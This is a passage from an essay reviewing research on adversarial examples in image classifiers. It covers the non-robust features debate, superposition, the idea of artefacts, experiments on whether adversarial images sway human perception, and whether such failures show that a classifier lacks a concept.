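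Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *Discussion and Author Responses*, agree that the relabelled pictures pass on the first network's features, and say that this was their point. If those features had been accidents of one network, a second network that learned them would have done badly on new photographs. The reply seems right on this point. Wallace shows that this kind of teaching can work without perturbations, but that doesn't explain how a network could learn to recognise real cats from perturbed birds unless the perturbations contained something associated with real cats.

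### Adversarial examples that teach nothing

None of this shows that every adversarial example contains a useful feature. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, built some that don't. An ordinary attack that aims to make a network call a dog a plane may turn the picture slightly bluer, because planes usually appear against the sky. To keep out clues of this kind, Nakkiran trained ten further networks on the same task and searched for a perturbed image $x'$ that minimises

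$$L(f, x', t) + \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} L(f_i, x', y)$$

where $f$ is the network under attack, $t$ the target label, $y$ the correct label and $f_1$ to $f_{10}$ the other networks. The first term is small when $f$ gives the target label, and the second is small when the others still give the correct one. The search therefore favours changes that fool one network and nothing else.

Nakkiran then repeated the relabelling experiment, with the next label on the list, using both kinds of perturbation.

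| Budget and attack | Fools its own network | Fools a newly trained network in the same way | New network trained on relabelled pictures: correct answers | Same network: answers that follow the shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per pixel, ordinary | 99.6% | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Per pixel, Nakkiran's | 98.6% | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| Whole image, ordinary | 99.9% | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
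| Whole image, Nakkiran's | 99.3% | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Nakkiran's perturbations almost always fooled the target network but hardly ever fooled other networks. Networks trained on the perturbed images learned the shifted labels from the visible content of the images, as a person would have, rather than from the perturbations.

In a second demonstration, a network learned to tell all-white squares from all-black ones. The pixels had slight noise, and about a tenth of the training pictures had the wrong label. No fragile clue separates black from white, yet once the network had memorised the wrong labels, a change of 0.01, on a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, altered its answer on nearly every test picture. The same network was robust after a single pass through the training pictures, so memorising the wrong labels had made it fragile.

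Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never denied that such bugs exist, and claimed only that fixing them would leave the vulnerability that comes from useful features. They add that Nakkiran's results strengthen the link between transfer and useful features, since training on the perturbations that don't transfer to other models also fails to produce a classifier that works on ordinary images. Nakkiran agrees that standard attacks tend to find features, so the two sides disagree little on the main point.

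The table qualifies Engstrom and colleagues' claim that networks preferred the hidden clue to the visible one. In the original experiment, networks did follow the hidden clue more often, by 43.7% to 16.2%. But with Nakkiran's per-pixel budget, networks trained on ordinary perturbations followed the visible clue more often, by 40.4% to 23.7%. How strongly a network prefers fragile clues seems to depend on how the attacker makes the perturbations.

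Nakkiran also calls the definition of a non-robust feature vacuous. For any robust feature, one can construct a fragile one that agrees with it on all natural images, so every dataset contains non-robust features by that definition. Engstrom and colleagues concede that the definition is too loose, since it includes, for example, the sum of a useful robust feature and a useless fragile one. They point out that their experiment rules this case out, because a perturbation would alter only the useless part and the network would learn to associate the useful part with the wrong label.

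### Do the features help with other tasks?

A feature may help a network predict labels but be of little use for anything else. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) propose that a truly useful feature should help a network however it is trained. Besides training with labels, they tried three kinds of self-supervised learning, in which a network learns from the pictures alone. One network learned to match two altered versions of the same picture, another to fill in missing patches, and a third to remove noise.

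Each network trained on pictures carrying either robust or non-robust features. Li and colleagues then fitted a linear classifier to what the network had learned and divided its accuracy by the same method's accuracy on the original pictures. The final score for each kind of feature is its lowest ratio among the four methods. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust features 0.307. The two kinds had seemed about equally useful when Ilyas and colleagues looked only at training with labels.

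Non-robust features taken from a self-supervised network transferred no better. Features from the network that learned by matching altered pictures gave 60.0% accuracy when another network learned the same way, but 18.7% when it learned from labels and 10.1% when it learned by filling in patches. Adversarial examples also transferred well between different network designs trained with labels, but poorly between training methods, even when the design was the same. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one training method.

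This is good evidence that the features are narrow, but weaker evidence that they aren't real. In the non-robust training set, each picture still visibly shows what it showed before the perturbation, which is unrelated to its new label. A network that learns to fill in patches is trained without the labels, so its training favours the visible content over the faint pattern that predicts them. The relabelling experiment suggests that this pattern is present in real photographs of cats, and the network's failure to use it doesn't show otherwise.

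Li and colleagues also re-examined the filtered pictures using AutoAttack at the same budget and measured a robust accuracy of about 19%, close to the original 22%. But networks that learned from such pictures by other methods had almost no robustness, with robust accuracy as low as 0.23% when an attacker could change each pixel by up to four brightness steps. Filtered pictures alone don't make a classifier robust, which is a further reason to look for causes inside the network.

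### Too many features in too few dimensions

One such cause may be the way a network stores what it has learned. A layer of a network represents each image as a list of, say, 512 numbers. Researchers who study the inside of networks often think of a feature as a direction in the space of these lists. Only 512 directions can be at right angles to one another, but a layer can hold many more features if their directions overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap usually does little harm because most features are absent from most images, so overlapping features seldom occur together. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) take up a suggestion from 2022 that attackers exploit the overlap.

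If feature $i$ has direction $v_i$ and is present with strength $a_i$, the layer's reading for feature $j$ is

$$a_j + \sum_{i \ne j} a_i\,(v_j \cdot v_i)$$

The first term is the feature's real strength, and the sum is interference from the other features. Suppose a layer has two dimensions and three features: *cat* in direction (1, 0), *dog* in direction (0, 1) and *leaves* in direction (−0.6, 0.8). If a picture contains only one of these things, that thing gets the highest reading. For example, a picture of a cat puts the layer at (1, 0), where the readings are 1 for cat, 0 for dog and −0.6 for leaves.

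Suppose a perturbation activates *leaves* with strength 0.75 and doesn't activate the other two features. The layer moves to (1, 0) + 0.75 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.55, 0.6). The readings become 0.55 for cat, 0.6 for dog and 0.15 for leaves, so the network classifies the image as "dog", although nothing in the picture has activated the dog feature. If the layer had a third dimension, *leaves* could be at right angles to both *cat* and *dog*, and the attack would change neither reading. In a real layer, the attacker can also activate many features weakly. If 75 features overlapped with *cat* and *dog* in this way, each would need a strength of only 0.01.

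Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks trained to compress 100 artificial features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When each feature occurred more rarely in the data, the networks stored more features and became more vulnerable, although vulnerability dipped when they stored features in opposite pairs. Making the networks more robust through adversarial training also reduced superposition.

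Their evidence from a full-sized network, ResNet18, is less direct, because nobody can yet measure superposition in such a network, let alone adjust it. Gorton and Lewis instead used a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to reconstruct a layer's activity from a small number of features, and treated a larger reconstruction error as a sign of more superposition. The error was smaller for more robust versions of ResNet18. They could think of no other reason for this, but that is weak evidence that there isn't one.

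Gorton and Lewis also counted the features that the autoencoder found active in the last stage of the network. A multi-step attack raised the average from 126 to 351, which fits the idea that attacks work by activating many interfering features. The single-step attack behind the panda picture raised it only to 128, so the pattern isn't common to all attacks. They say they can't tell how much of a real network's vulnerability comes from superposition.

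*Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence from an artificial task in which the correct answer could be computed after any perturbation. When the network had as many dimensions as categories, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded, because every change that altered the network's answer also altered the correct answer. With fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded and closely followed the direction predicted from the overlaps.

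The overlaps also explained why attacks transfer between networks. When the features in the data occurred independently, separately trained networks arranged them differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. When strong correlations in the data forced the networks to arrange the features in nearly the same way, 98% transferred.

Stevinson and colleagues then trained networks on real photographs, with a narrow layer just before the final answer, and checked whether the overlaps between categories in that layer predicted how an attack would move the other categories' scores. On CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, the correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions and 0.16 when it had ten. The two-dimensional network classified only 58.7% of ordinary pictures correctly, so the theory works best for networks too inaccurate for practical use. A common training penalty on large parameters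 can produce similar compression without a narrow layer, and under a heavy penalty the correlation rose to 0.79. The experiments establish that superposition is enough to make a network vulnerable, but Stevinson and colleagues explicitly do not claim that it is necessary.

Superposition can be compatible with Ilyas and colleagues' account. Gorton and Lewis suggest that networks can learn from the relabelled pictures because the perturbations contain combinations of many useful features that interfere with one another, though they haven't tested this. If they are right, the perturbed picture of a bird may contain traces of many other features rather than any hidden feature of cats. Because the network's representations of features overlap, those traces would together produce the classification "cat".

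### Artefacts

Buckner argues that some non-robust features may be artefacts, which are regular patterns that arise from the interaction between an instrument and the world. This would be a third category in a debate that has mostly treated a pattern as either a real signal or noise. An artefact can carry reliable information and still mislead anyone who doesn't know where it comes from. For example, the pitch of a train's horn seems to drop as the train passes. A naive listener may conclude that the horn has changed, but someone who knows about the Doppler effect can use the drop to work out the train's speed.

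The Gibbs phenomenon is an example closer to computing. Engineers often approximate a signal by adding up smooth waves. Where the signal jumps suddenly, the sum overshoots, and adding more waves moves the overshoot closer to the jump without removing it. Engineers can use the overshoot to locate the jump, but not to estimate the signal's height there.

*Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, Buckner's longer treatment, adds a personal example. When Buckner cycled through a German forest on sunny days, the light flickering through the trees reliably triggered a migraine aura, a jagged shape that spreads across the field of vision. At the time, the aura was a perfect sign that Buckner was cycling through that forest, but nobody would call it a feature of the forest.

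The relabelling experiment shows that a pattern helps to predict labels on new photographs, but these examples show that an artefact can do that too. Still, a pattern isn't an artefact just because people can't see it. Many birds, for example, have an extra type of colour receptor and can see real contrasts in plumage that looks uniformly dull to most people.

Buckner suggests several ways to tell the difference. One is to find out which choices in a network's design produce which patterns. Another is to see whether very different methods find the same pattern, and a third is to test whether acting on the pattern changes anything else in the world. Li and colleagues' experiment resembles the second test, and its result somewhat favours the view that the patterns are artefacts, though they don't use that word. The result is not decisive, because a method can miss a real pattern that nothing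 led it to detect.

Whether something is an artefact can also depend on the purpose. Lens flare is usually a flaw in a photograph, but the director J. J. Abrams wanted it in *Star Trek*. Similarly, a processing artefact that predicts the label may be good enough for someone who only needs to sort ordinary pictures, but not for someone who wants the classifier to respond to the pandas themselves.

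### Did the classifier make a mistake?

On all of these accounts, "gibbon" is the wrong answer for the panda picture, because such a small change leaves it a picture of a panda. The accounts differ on what caused the classifier's error.

If Ilyas and colleagues are right about a given picture, the classifier is like a detective misled by a planted fingerprint. Its conclusion is false, but it relied on a feature that had been a good guide in every earlier case. The error lies in how much weight it gave that feature relative to the rest of the image, and ordinary training did nothing to correct that weighting. The findings of Li and colleagues narrow this defence of the classifier, because on those findings the feature's value is largely tied to one way of learning.

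A classifier's mistakes on Nakkiran's adversarial examples can't be defended this way. The images contain no detectable evidence for the wrong label, and another network with the same training would almost never assign that label, so it is simply an error peculiar to one network.

If superposition is the cause, the network may have good features for cats and dogs and still classify a cat as a dog because other features interfere with them. Optimists will like this explanation best, since the fault would lie in how the network stores features, and it may still have learned the right ones. An artefact is a real, meaningful pattern that the network misinterprets, treating it as a sign of the animal when it is partly a product of the network's own processing.

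These explanations can each be true of different pictures, or even of different parts of one perturbation, so we can't tell which kind of mistake a classifier made just from its failure under attack. Evidence that people respond to some of the same hidden patterns would count against the view that all of them are peculiar to machines. Even a classifier that uses a real signal may lack the concept *panda*, if having the concept requires giving more weight to the visible animal than to the signal.

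## Do adversarial images fool people too?

People respond to some of the perturbations that fool classifiers, but usually so weakly that experimenters need special conditions to detect the effect. This matters to the hopeful argument because people certainly have the concept *cat*. If a perturbation can make a person call a cat a dog, such a mistake can't by itself prove that the concept is missing. How strongly this supports the claim that a classifier has the concept depends on how closely its mistakes resemble human ones.

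### Pictures shown for a sixteenth of a second

Nobody can compute a gradient for a human brain, so attacking one means relying on transfer. Elsayed and colleagues searched for perturbations that fooled ten networks at once, expecting these to be more likely to fool people too. They also blurred each picture towards its edges before passing it to the networks, because human vision is sharp only near the centre of gaze.

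The 38 subjects each classified between 140 and 950 pictures. Each picture appeared for 63 milliseconds (71 in some sessions), followed by a rapid series of random high-contrast patterns, which limits how long the brain can process the image. The subject pressed one of two buttons to choose between cat and dog, spider and snake, or broccoli and cabbage, depending on the session. The perturbation could change each pixel value by up to 32 brightness steps, four times the customary limit for CIFAR-10, and people could see the change.

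A drop in accuracy would prove little on its own, because any disturbance makes a picture harder to recognise. As a control, the team added the same perturbations upside down, which kept the amount of disturbance the same but broke its alignment with the picture. The flipped perturbations changed the answers of two test networks less than 1.5% of the time, while the upright ones fooled them 57% to 89% of the time.

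People also did worse with the upright versions, including 22 of the 35 subjects who sorted cats and dogs, 16 of the 24 who sorted spiders and snakes, and 23 of the 32 who sorted vegetables. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* (Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues, 2023) reports a 95% confidence interval of 4 to 9 percentage points for the average difference in error rate. That figure comes from an experiment whose group sizes match these, so it appears to be the same experiment.

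Some trials offered no right answer. A subject sorting cats and dogs might see an aeroplane, perturbed towards "dog" with a slightly larger budget of 40. In all three groups, people chose the targeted category more than half the time. Poor image quality can't explain this preference, because it gives no reason to favour one wrong answer over the other. The bias was clear when people answered quickly but not statistically detectable when they answered slowly.

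The pictures generally did not fool people who had unlimited time to look. Elsayed and colleagues suggest two explanations. The brain has many feedback connections, which the networks they used lack, and given time these connections may correct a first impression. Alternatively, people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to perturbations that a search on such networks doesn't find. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

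### Comparing pictures without a time limit

To look for an effect at smaller budgets, Veerabadran and colleagues asked people to compare pictures rather than say what a picture showed. In three experiments with nearly 400 participants each, they displayed two altered versions of the same photograph side by side for as long as the participant wanted, and asked which looked more like, say, a cat. Both versions plainly showed the same thing, so participants couldn't choose between them by their obvious content. The budgets were 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps.

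| What the two versions were | Example of the question | What the comparison rules out | Bias towards the networks' choice (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cat made more cat-like or less cat-like for networks | Which looks more like a cat? | A preference that arises only from an odd question | 3 to 5 points |
| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object with that perturbation flipped left to right | Which looks more like a cat? | A difference in the amount of perturbation | 5 to 7 points |
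| Another object perturbed towards "cat", and the same object perturbed towards "truck" | Which looks more like a cat? In other blocks of trials, which looks more like a truck? | A general preference for one version, whatever the question | 5 to 7 points |

Each design has a weakness that the others help to offset. The effect in the first might come just from sharpening one cat and blurring the other. In the second, the upright perturbation is more noticeable than the flipped one, although a control experiment indicated that people weren't choosing on that basis. The third avoids both problems but asks people which of two omelettes looks more like a cat, and some of them may have been unsure what that meant.

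The bias appeared for every category tested and grew with the budget. It was barely detectable at two brightness steps. In the third design, people chose in the predicted direction 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network that wasn't used to make the perturbations did so 85.3% of the time. This comparison is fairer than one with the network under attack, because the search targeted neither the people nor the test network. It is still uneven, since networks have more in common with one another than with a brain.

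People made few errors when they had to name a single picture, even at 16 steps, so the images did not fool them in the ordinary sense. The faint pattern determined the networks' answers but at most broke ties for people. It still swayed people in the same direction as the networks, so at least some of what it contains is not specific to machines. Veerabadran and colleagues attribute the agreement to subtle statistical regularities in natural images that both people and networks pick up.

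A fifth experiment gives some idea of what those regularities are. Participants compared perturbations from two types of network with almost equal accuracy on ImageNet. Convolutional networks build up their answer from small neighbouring patches, while self-attention networks can relate distant parts of the picture from the start. Participants preferred the self-attention network's versions by 10 to 13 percentage points. Its perturbations followed the edges of objects more closely, and it relied somewhat more on shape. The self-attention network matched human judgement better even though its structure is less like that of the visual system.

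### Can people guess what the machine said?

Another way to look for similarities between human and machine vision is to ask people to predict a classifier's mistakes. In *Humans can decipher adversarial images* (2019), Zhou and Firestone told subjects that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to work out what the answers were. Many of the pictures were "fooling images", patterns that look like no particular object but that a network confidently labels. For instance, the network labeled a round golden blob a "bagel".

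When subjects chose between the machine's label and a random one, they picked the machine's 74% of the time. They did better than chance in all eight experiments, which also covered images like television static, altered handwritten digits, photographs with a small noisy patch in one corner, and computer-generated objects with misleading textures. In one version, subjects didn't have to think about a machine and just answered "What is this?" by choosing from 48 labels. Even then, 90% of them agreed with the machine more often than chance.

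Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers (2020), in *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?*, objected to that way of counting. A subject who matched the machine on 2 of 48 pictures counted as agreeing with it, and by the same rule about 45% of blindfolded subjects would have done so. Dujmović and colleagues used the original data to compute how often people and the machine gave the same answer.

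| Task in Zhou and Firestone's experiments | Subjects above chance | Average agreement with the machine | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fooling images, machine's label or a random one | 98% | 74.2% | 50% |
| Fooling images, machine's first or second choice | 91% | 61.6% | 50% |
| Fooling images, 48 labels | 88% | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Television static, eight images | 81% | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered digits, nine labels | 89% | 16.0% | 11.1% |
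| Photographs with a noisy patch, two labels | 87% | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-generated objects, two labels | 83% | 59.6% | 50% |

Both columns are correct, but they measure different things. The first shows that nearly everyone could infer something about the machine's label, and the second shows that it was usually not much. In the two experiments with 48 labels, none of the 335 subjects agreed with the machine on as many as half the pictures. Agreement also varied widely between pictures. Almost anyone would recognise the fooling image that the network called a chain-link fence, because it looks like one, but on 21 of the 48 pictures in one experiment people did no better than chance.

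Dujmović and colleagues suspected that subjects were making educated guesses from colour or curvature. One fooling image, which a network labelled a volcano, contains a fluorescent orange curve. "Volcano" is a sensible guess when the other options are random, but the curve also fits "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp". In a test with ten such pictures and four options each, subjects chose the network's label 49.8% of the time when the alternatives were random and 28.5% when they were chosen to fit the image. Chance was 25%. The network could also have chosen any of these alternatives, but it gave its own label more than 99% confidence.

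The experimenters picked the competing labels by eye to share features with each picture, so those labels were bound to lower agreement somewhat. The result is good evidence that people couldn't single out the machine's category, but the pictures may still contain real information about it. In another experiment, which is harder to dispute, they generated new static-like images with a standard attack and asked people which of three matched a given category. Agreement was at chance overall and wasn't significantly better for any single image. Even for images that at least nine of ten networks labelled alike, people agreed with the networks less often than chance once the options were competitive.

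Zhou and Firestone had already doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the panda picture, even when given only two options. They suggested that the limits of eyesight may explain this, since a change too small to appear on a screen can't be used to test how people categorise images. Dujmović and colleagues reply that the limits of eyesight don't explain their own results, because networks also rely on patterns that people can see but ignore.

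The re-analysis doesn't undermine another of Zhou and Firestone's points, that people distinguish between looking *like* something and looking *to be* that thing. A person can see that a cloud looks like a dog without thinking it is one. An ordinary classifier can't make this distinction, because it has to choose one of its labels for every picture. Some of its "mistakes" on abstract patterns may therefore be no stranger than a person's answer to "If this blob were something, what would it be?" This explanation works less well for a misclassified photograph of a panda, because the correct label was available.

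### Perturbations from robust models

The perturbations in these experiments mostly came from ordinary networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used adversarially trained networks instead and found a much larger effect on people.

The team used an ordinary version and three robust versions of the network ResNet50 to guide changes to photographs. In one task, they searched for any change that would make the network stop giving the correct category. In the other, they searched for a change that would make it give a chosen category, so the same picture of a dog could be altered separately towards each of the eight other categories. The 119 subjects, recruited online, saw each picture for 200 milliseconds, with no masking pattern afterwards. They then had unlimited time to choose among nine answers: dog, cat, frog, turtle,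 bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each session included simple shapes so that the team could estimate how often a subject answered carelessly and correct for it.

The budget limited the change over the whole image, as in Ilyas and colleagues' experiments. At a budget of 30, when the best robust network guided the perturbations, people chose a category other than the original about 90% of the time. Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people at the same budget.

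Someone guessing at random among nine answers would miss the original category 89% of the time, so the 90% figure alone might mean only that the perturbation had made the picture unrecognizable. The targeted task rules this out, because about 60% of answers moved to the category that the researchers had chosen in advance, compared with the 11% or so expected from guessing. The researchers also blended the starting photograph with a real photograph of the target category, up to the same perturbation budget. This didn't change people's answers, so a robust model finds much more efficient changes than a simple cross-fade.

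The method also worked with other starting images. It produced the chosen answer 51% of the time for photographs of the same nine categories from a different source, 55% for miscellaneous pictures from the internet, and 70% for pure noise. When the researchers targeted two categories at once, such as frog and bird, they often got pictures in which people saw one or the other. Varying the viewing time between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference.

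The guide trained with a budget of 3 disrupted people's answers more efficiently than the guides trained with 1 or 10, so more robust training was not always better. To compare people with machines, the team tested separately trained networks of the same type as the guide. Like the people, these networks had played no part in the search. Perturbations typically had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted the robust networks. The gap was much larger for ordinary networks, because perturbations made with one ordinary network fooled others at budgets that left people unaffected.

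### What a budget of 30 allows

Gaziv and colleagues call these perturbations "low-norm" in the sense that random noise of the same total size doesn't stop people from recognising a picture, and that 30 is well below the typical distance between two unrelated ImageNet photographs, about 130. The term doesn't imply that the changes are invisible.

The pictures contain 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 values between 0 and 1. If the budget were spread evenly, each value would change by

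$$\frac{30}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.077,$$

or about 20 brightness steps. The change in the panda picture was less than one step. A budget of 8 steps per pixel value, the customary limit for CIFAR-10, corresponds to at most 12 on this scale for a picture of this size, and the 4 steps customary for ImageNet correspond to at most 6. The robust guide itself had trained with a budget of 3, a tenth of what it could use on people.

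The perturbation doesn't have to be even, either. A limit on the total change allows a large change in one place if the rest of the picture stays nearly the same. If only a tenth of the values change, a limit of 30 allows each to change by about 62 steps, enough to darken an outline or paint in an eye.

For people, the direction of a change matters much more than its size, and robust models are far better at finding the directions that matter. Elsayed and colleagues allowed every pixel value to change by 32 steps, which is more than 20, but with ordinary networks as guides they raised people's error rate by only a few percentage points. The two experiments differ in too many ways to compare strictly, but Gaziv and colleagues found the same contrast between ordinary and robust models when they held the size of the change fixed.

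### Pictures on the border between two categories

If networks and people have similar category boundaries, people should disagree about what a picture on a network's boundary shows. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this with handwritten digits in *Synthesizing Images on Perceptual Boundaries of ANNs*. They steered an image generator towards pictures that one network would classify as, say, a 3 and another as a 7, or that a single network would rate as equally likely to be either. The generator had learned what real digits look like, so the results looked like handwriting rather than static.

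Wei and colleagues recruited 400 people online and kept the data from the 246 who passed attention checks, which left 116,715 judgements of nearly 20,000 pictures. More than half the pictures produced real disagreement. For close to 80% of them, at least four-fifths of the answers were one of the two intended digits, although sometimes nearly everyone chose the same one.

The networks' uncertainty was a poor predictor of which pictures people would disagree about. For one network, the correlation between its uncertainty and people's was only 0.08, but it rose to 0.74 after further training on people's answers. So the networks' boundaries led to ambiguous pictures often enough to be useful, but the networks had to learn from people how ambiguous each picture was.

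The same study came closer than any other to attacking a particular person. Eighteen people each judged about 500 digits in a laboratory, and the researchers trained a separate copy of a network to imitate each of them. For each of 18 pairs of participants, they generated pictures that the pair's two copies classified as different digits. Among the pictures on which one person chose one of the intended digits and the other person chose the other, the share that matched the copies' predictions was about 12% higher than for pictures that weren't tailored to the pair. That is a modest gain from a small amount of data, but it suggests that individuals have their own boundaries between digits and that a patient experimenter can find them. It doesn't show that anyone was fooled, because a scrawl halfway between a 3 and a 7 has no correct reading.

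### Where robust models and people still part ways

Robust models are good guides to human perception, but Reznik and colleagues found that they do not classify images much as people do. They used the images mentioned earlier, which they made by using an image generator to search for pictures that one robust model confidently labeled as one thing, such as "lion", and another confidently labeled as something else, such as "race car". Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with no time limit, for a total of 1,008 pictures.

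The four models used to make the pictures matched people's choices between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The average had to be about 50%, because each picture set two models against each other and any choice agreed with exactly one of them. But no model did much better than the others. If people had shared one model's categories, apart from ordinary human inconsistency, that model would have scored about 86% in the researchers' simulations. The majority choice of the other participants predicted a person's answer about 86% of the time, so the pictures did not simply confuse people. Even on pictures that all ten viewers put in the same category, the models' agreement with them stayed close to 50%.

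When a model judged pictures designed to make two *other* models disagree, it matched people between 65% and 72% of the time, so much of the failure was specific to the model under attack. But some of it was general, since the seventeen outside models had also agreed with people less than people agreed with one another. Among those seventeen, models with higher robust accuracy did not agree more closely with people.

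These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training keeps a model's answer stable within a small distance of real photographs, and to do this the model has to use features that people also use. The training does not constrain the model's answers on images further away, where a search can look for oddities. A model can therefore be useful for finding image changes that alter human perception and still put many of its decision boundaries in the wrong place.

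Other comparisons also show a gap between models and primates, including people. *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports that people outperformed every model at recognising photographs behind semi-transparent geometric patterns. With the heaviest patterns, the best models missed about 13% of the pictures that people identified. In *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, nine adversarially trained networks were slightly less similar to recordings from monkeys' visual cortex than ordinary networks were. The adversarially trained networks strongly resembled one another (0.69 on a scale where the average match to the monkeys was 0.27), so they may process images in a similar way that differs from how primates do.

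Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, looked for the opposite failure, in which a picture changes beyond recognition but the classifier's answer stays the same. For CIFAR-10 pictures, the search found alterations equivalent to about 74 brightness steps on every pixel value that left the network's correct label in place with nearly full confidence. Five volunteers recognised 85% of the unaltered pictures and 8% of the most heavily altered ones. These figures are rough because there were so few volunteers and only 12 judgements at the largest size. Random noise of the same size made the pictures just as hard for the volunteers to recognise. The surprising result is that the network's "frog" category includes pictures that look like coloured noise to people, and an adversarially trained network was no better in this respect. Ordinary classifiers are thus too sensitive to some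 changes and not sensitive enough to others.

### A mistake, or a picture of something else?

One could take the human results to mean that people have adversarial examples of their own, and that an attacker can use a robust model to find them. One could also say that the altered picture now really shows something else, and that people who give the new answer are right. At a budget of 30, it is no longer safe to follow the usual practice of assuming that the original label is still correct.

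Pixel distance is a poor guide to whether a picture's correct label has changed. One short stroke turns a handwritten 1 into a 7, and anyone who then reads it as a 7 is right. Perturbations from robust models often seem to change what a picture shows in this way. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes* (2025) used models of the brain's response to pictures to search for changes that would raise or lower the predicted activity of a region that responds to faces. With robust models, the pictures visibly became more or less face-like, while with ordinary models the changes looked like noise. When Bartoldson and colleagues sorted the attacked pictures they judged invalid, they found that some attacks had made the labelled object unrecognizable and others had added something that looked like a different kind of object. The altered picture of a house in which Fort's audience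 saw a road may be an example of the latter.

The second description therefore seems to fit the strongest effects in Gaziv and colleagues' study better. Most viewers gave the new answer even when they had 0.8 seconds to look, which is long enough to correct a first impression. But the experiment doesn't settle the matter, because viewers could only choose from nine single words. If they'd had unlimited time and could use their own words, some might have said "a dog that someone has drawn a beak on", and their quick answer of "bird" would then look more like a mistake.

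Elsayed and colleagues' flashed pictures fit the first description. A person who mistook a spider for a snake in 63 milliseconds would generally see a spider on a longer look and agree that the first answer was wrong. The researchers had designed the perturbation to cause that error, so the picture was fully an adversarial example for a person, though only under conditions that made people err on unaltered pictures too. Veerabadran and colleagues' pairs fit neither description. The participants could recognize an omelette, and their slight tendency to find one omelette more cat-like than another was a bias but not a mistake.

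Nobody knows how badly people would do in their own worst case. Every attack on a person has used a network as a stand-in for that person, so the measured error rates set only a lower limit on what a perfect attacker could achieve. Reznik and colleagues cite a suggestion that each person may have idiosyncratic weak spots, which have stayed hidden because nobody can run the search on an individual brain. The tailored digits are a small first step toward such a search. Even without a perfect attacker, perturbations made for other networks fool an ordinary classifier at a size of two brightness steps, where the same method barely shifts people's answers from chance.

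Nobody concludes from these experiments that people lack the concept *spider* or *dog*, and with good reason. The subjects who misread a flashed picture would correct themselves, those who compared omelettes never misnamed anything, and those who saw a bird where there had been a dog may well have been right. So the optimist can fairly claim that having a concept doesn't require a correct answer on every input, under every viewing condition, against every attacker. But none of these reasons applies to an ordinary classifier, which gives its wrong answer to a picture that hasn't visibly changed and would repeat it however often it was shown the picture. A pessimist can accept everything these experiments found about people and still think that nobody with the concept would make that mistake.

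## Does failing on adversarial images show that a classifier lacks the concept?

An ordinary classifier can label nearly every photograph of a cat correctly, but label one of them "truck" after an attacker changes the photograph's pixel values by one or two brightness levels. The optimist and the pessimist could agree on every measurement of this classifier and still disagree about whether it has the concept *cat*, because they differ on what it takes to have a concept.

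### Who attributes concepts to networks

Published opinion is divided on whether classifiers have concepts of any kind. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* describes a common belief among machine-learning researchers that networks must have developed the same concepts people use, because networks now do things that only people could do before, and people use concepts to do them. Some philosophers accept a modest version of this view. Räz (2023), in *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks*, argues that networks learn relations between concepts that nobody labelled for them. One network, trained only to sort scenes such as hangars and airfields, apparently learned something like the concept *airplane*.

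Others deny that classifiers learn concepts, and some of them cite adversarial examples as evidence. *Measuring the tendency of CNNs to Learn Surface Statistical Regularities* (2017) takes sensitivity to attack as a sign that networks do not capture abstractions. It also explains how a network could still label new photographs correctly by learning only superficial statistics, which correlate reliably with content in natural photographs.

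*Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) lists the belief that networks accidentally learn human concepts as a misconception in its field, mostly for reasons unrelated to attacks. Units that become active when a concept is present do not play the concept's causal role, and networks can solve simple classification tasks using shortcuts instead of abstract concepts. So the second premise of the hopeful argument needs a defence.

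### Sorting well, and what can get in the way

On an undemanding view, anyone who can tell cats from other things under normal conditions has the concept *cat*. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* requires "relatively" competent sorting and adds that people learn concepts by degrees. A child who can add positive numbers but not negative ones has partly learned addition. By this standard the classifier has the concept, since it still sorts competently despite a few errors on specially altered photographs.

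This standard is too easy to meet. A network trained to tell huskies from wolves may learn to detect snow in the background. It will do well on photographs like those in its training set, but hardly anyone would credit it with the concept *wolf*. The test conditions therefore have to vary enough to separate the animal from its usual surroundings. Someone then has to decide how much variation is fair, and the optimist and the pessimist disagree about whether to include an attacker's changes.

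Someone who thinks a classifier can have a concept despite these failures can draw on the philosophy of dispositions, or tendencies. A glass packed in foam is still fragile, but the foam masks its fragility by keeping it from breaking when someone drops it. If having the concept *cat* involves a tendency to respond to cats as cats, a perturbation might mask that tendency in the same way. People's tendencies can be masked too, for instance when a picture appears for only a sixteenth of a second.

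It is hard to tell a masked tendency from a missing one, because one could excuse any failure by inventing a mask for it. One test is to remove the supposed mask, as when a glass is taken out of its foam packing and breaks when struck. The classifier passes this test because it labels the unaltered photograph correctly. But the test is not enough, because a detector that relies on snow to identify wolves also passes when the snow is restored. It matters more that the glass keeps the structure that makes it fragile while it is in the foam.

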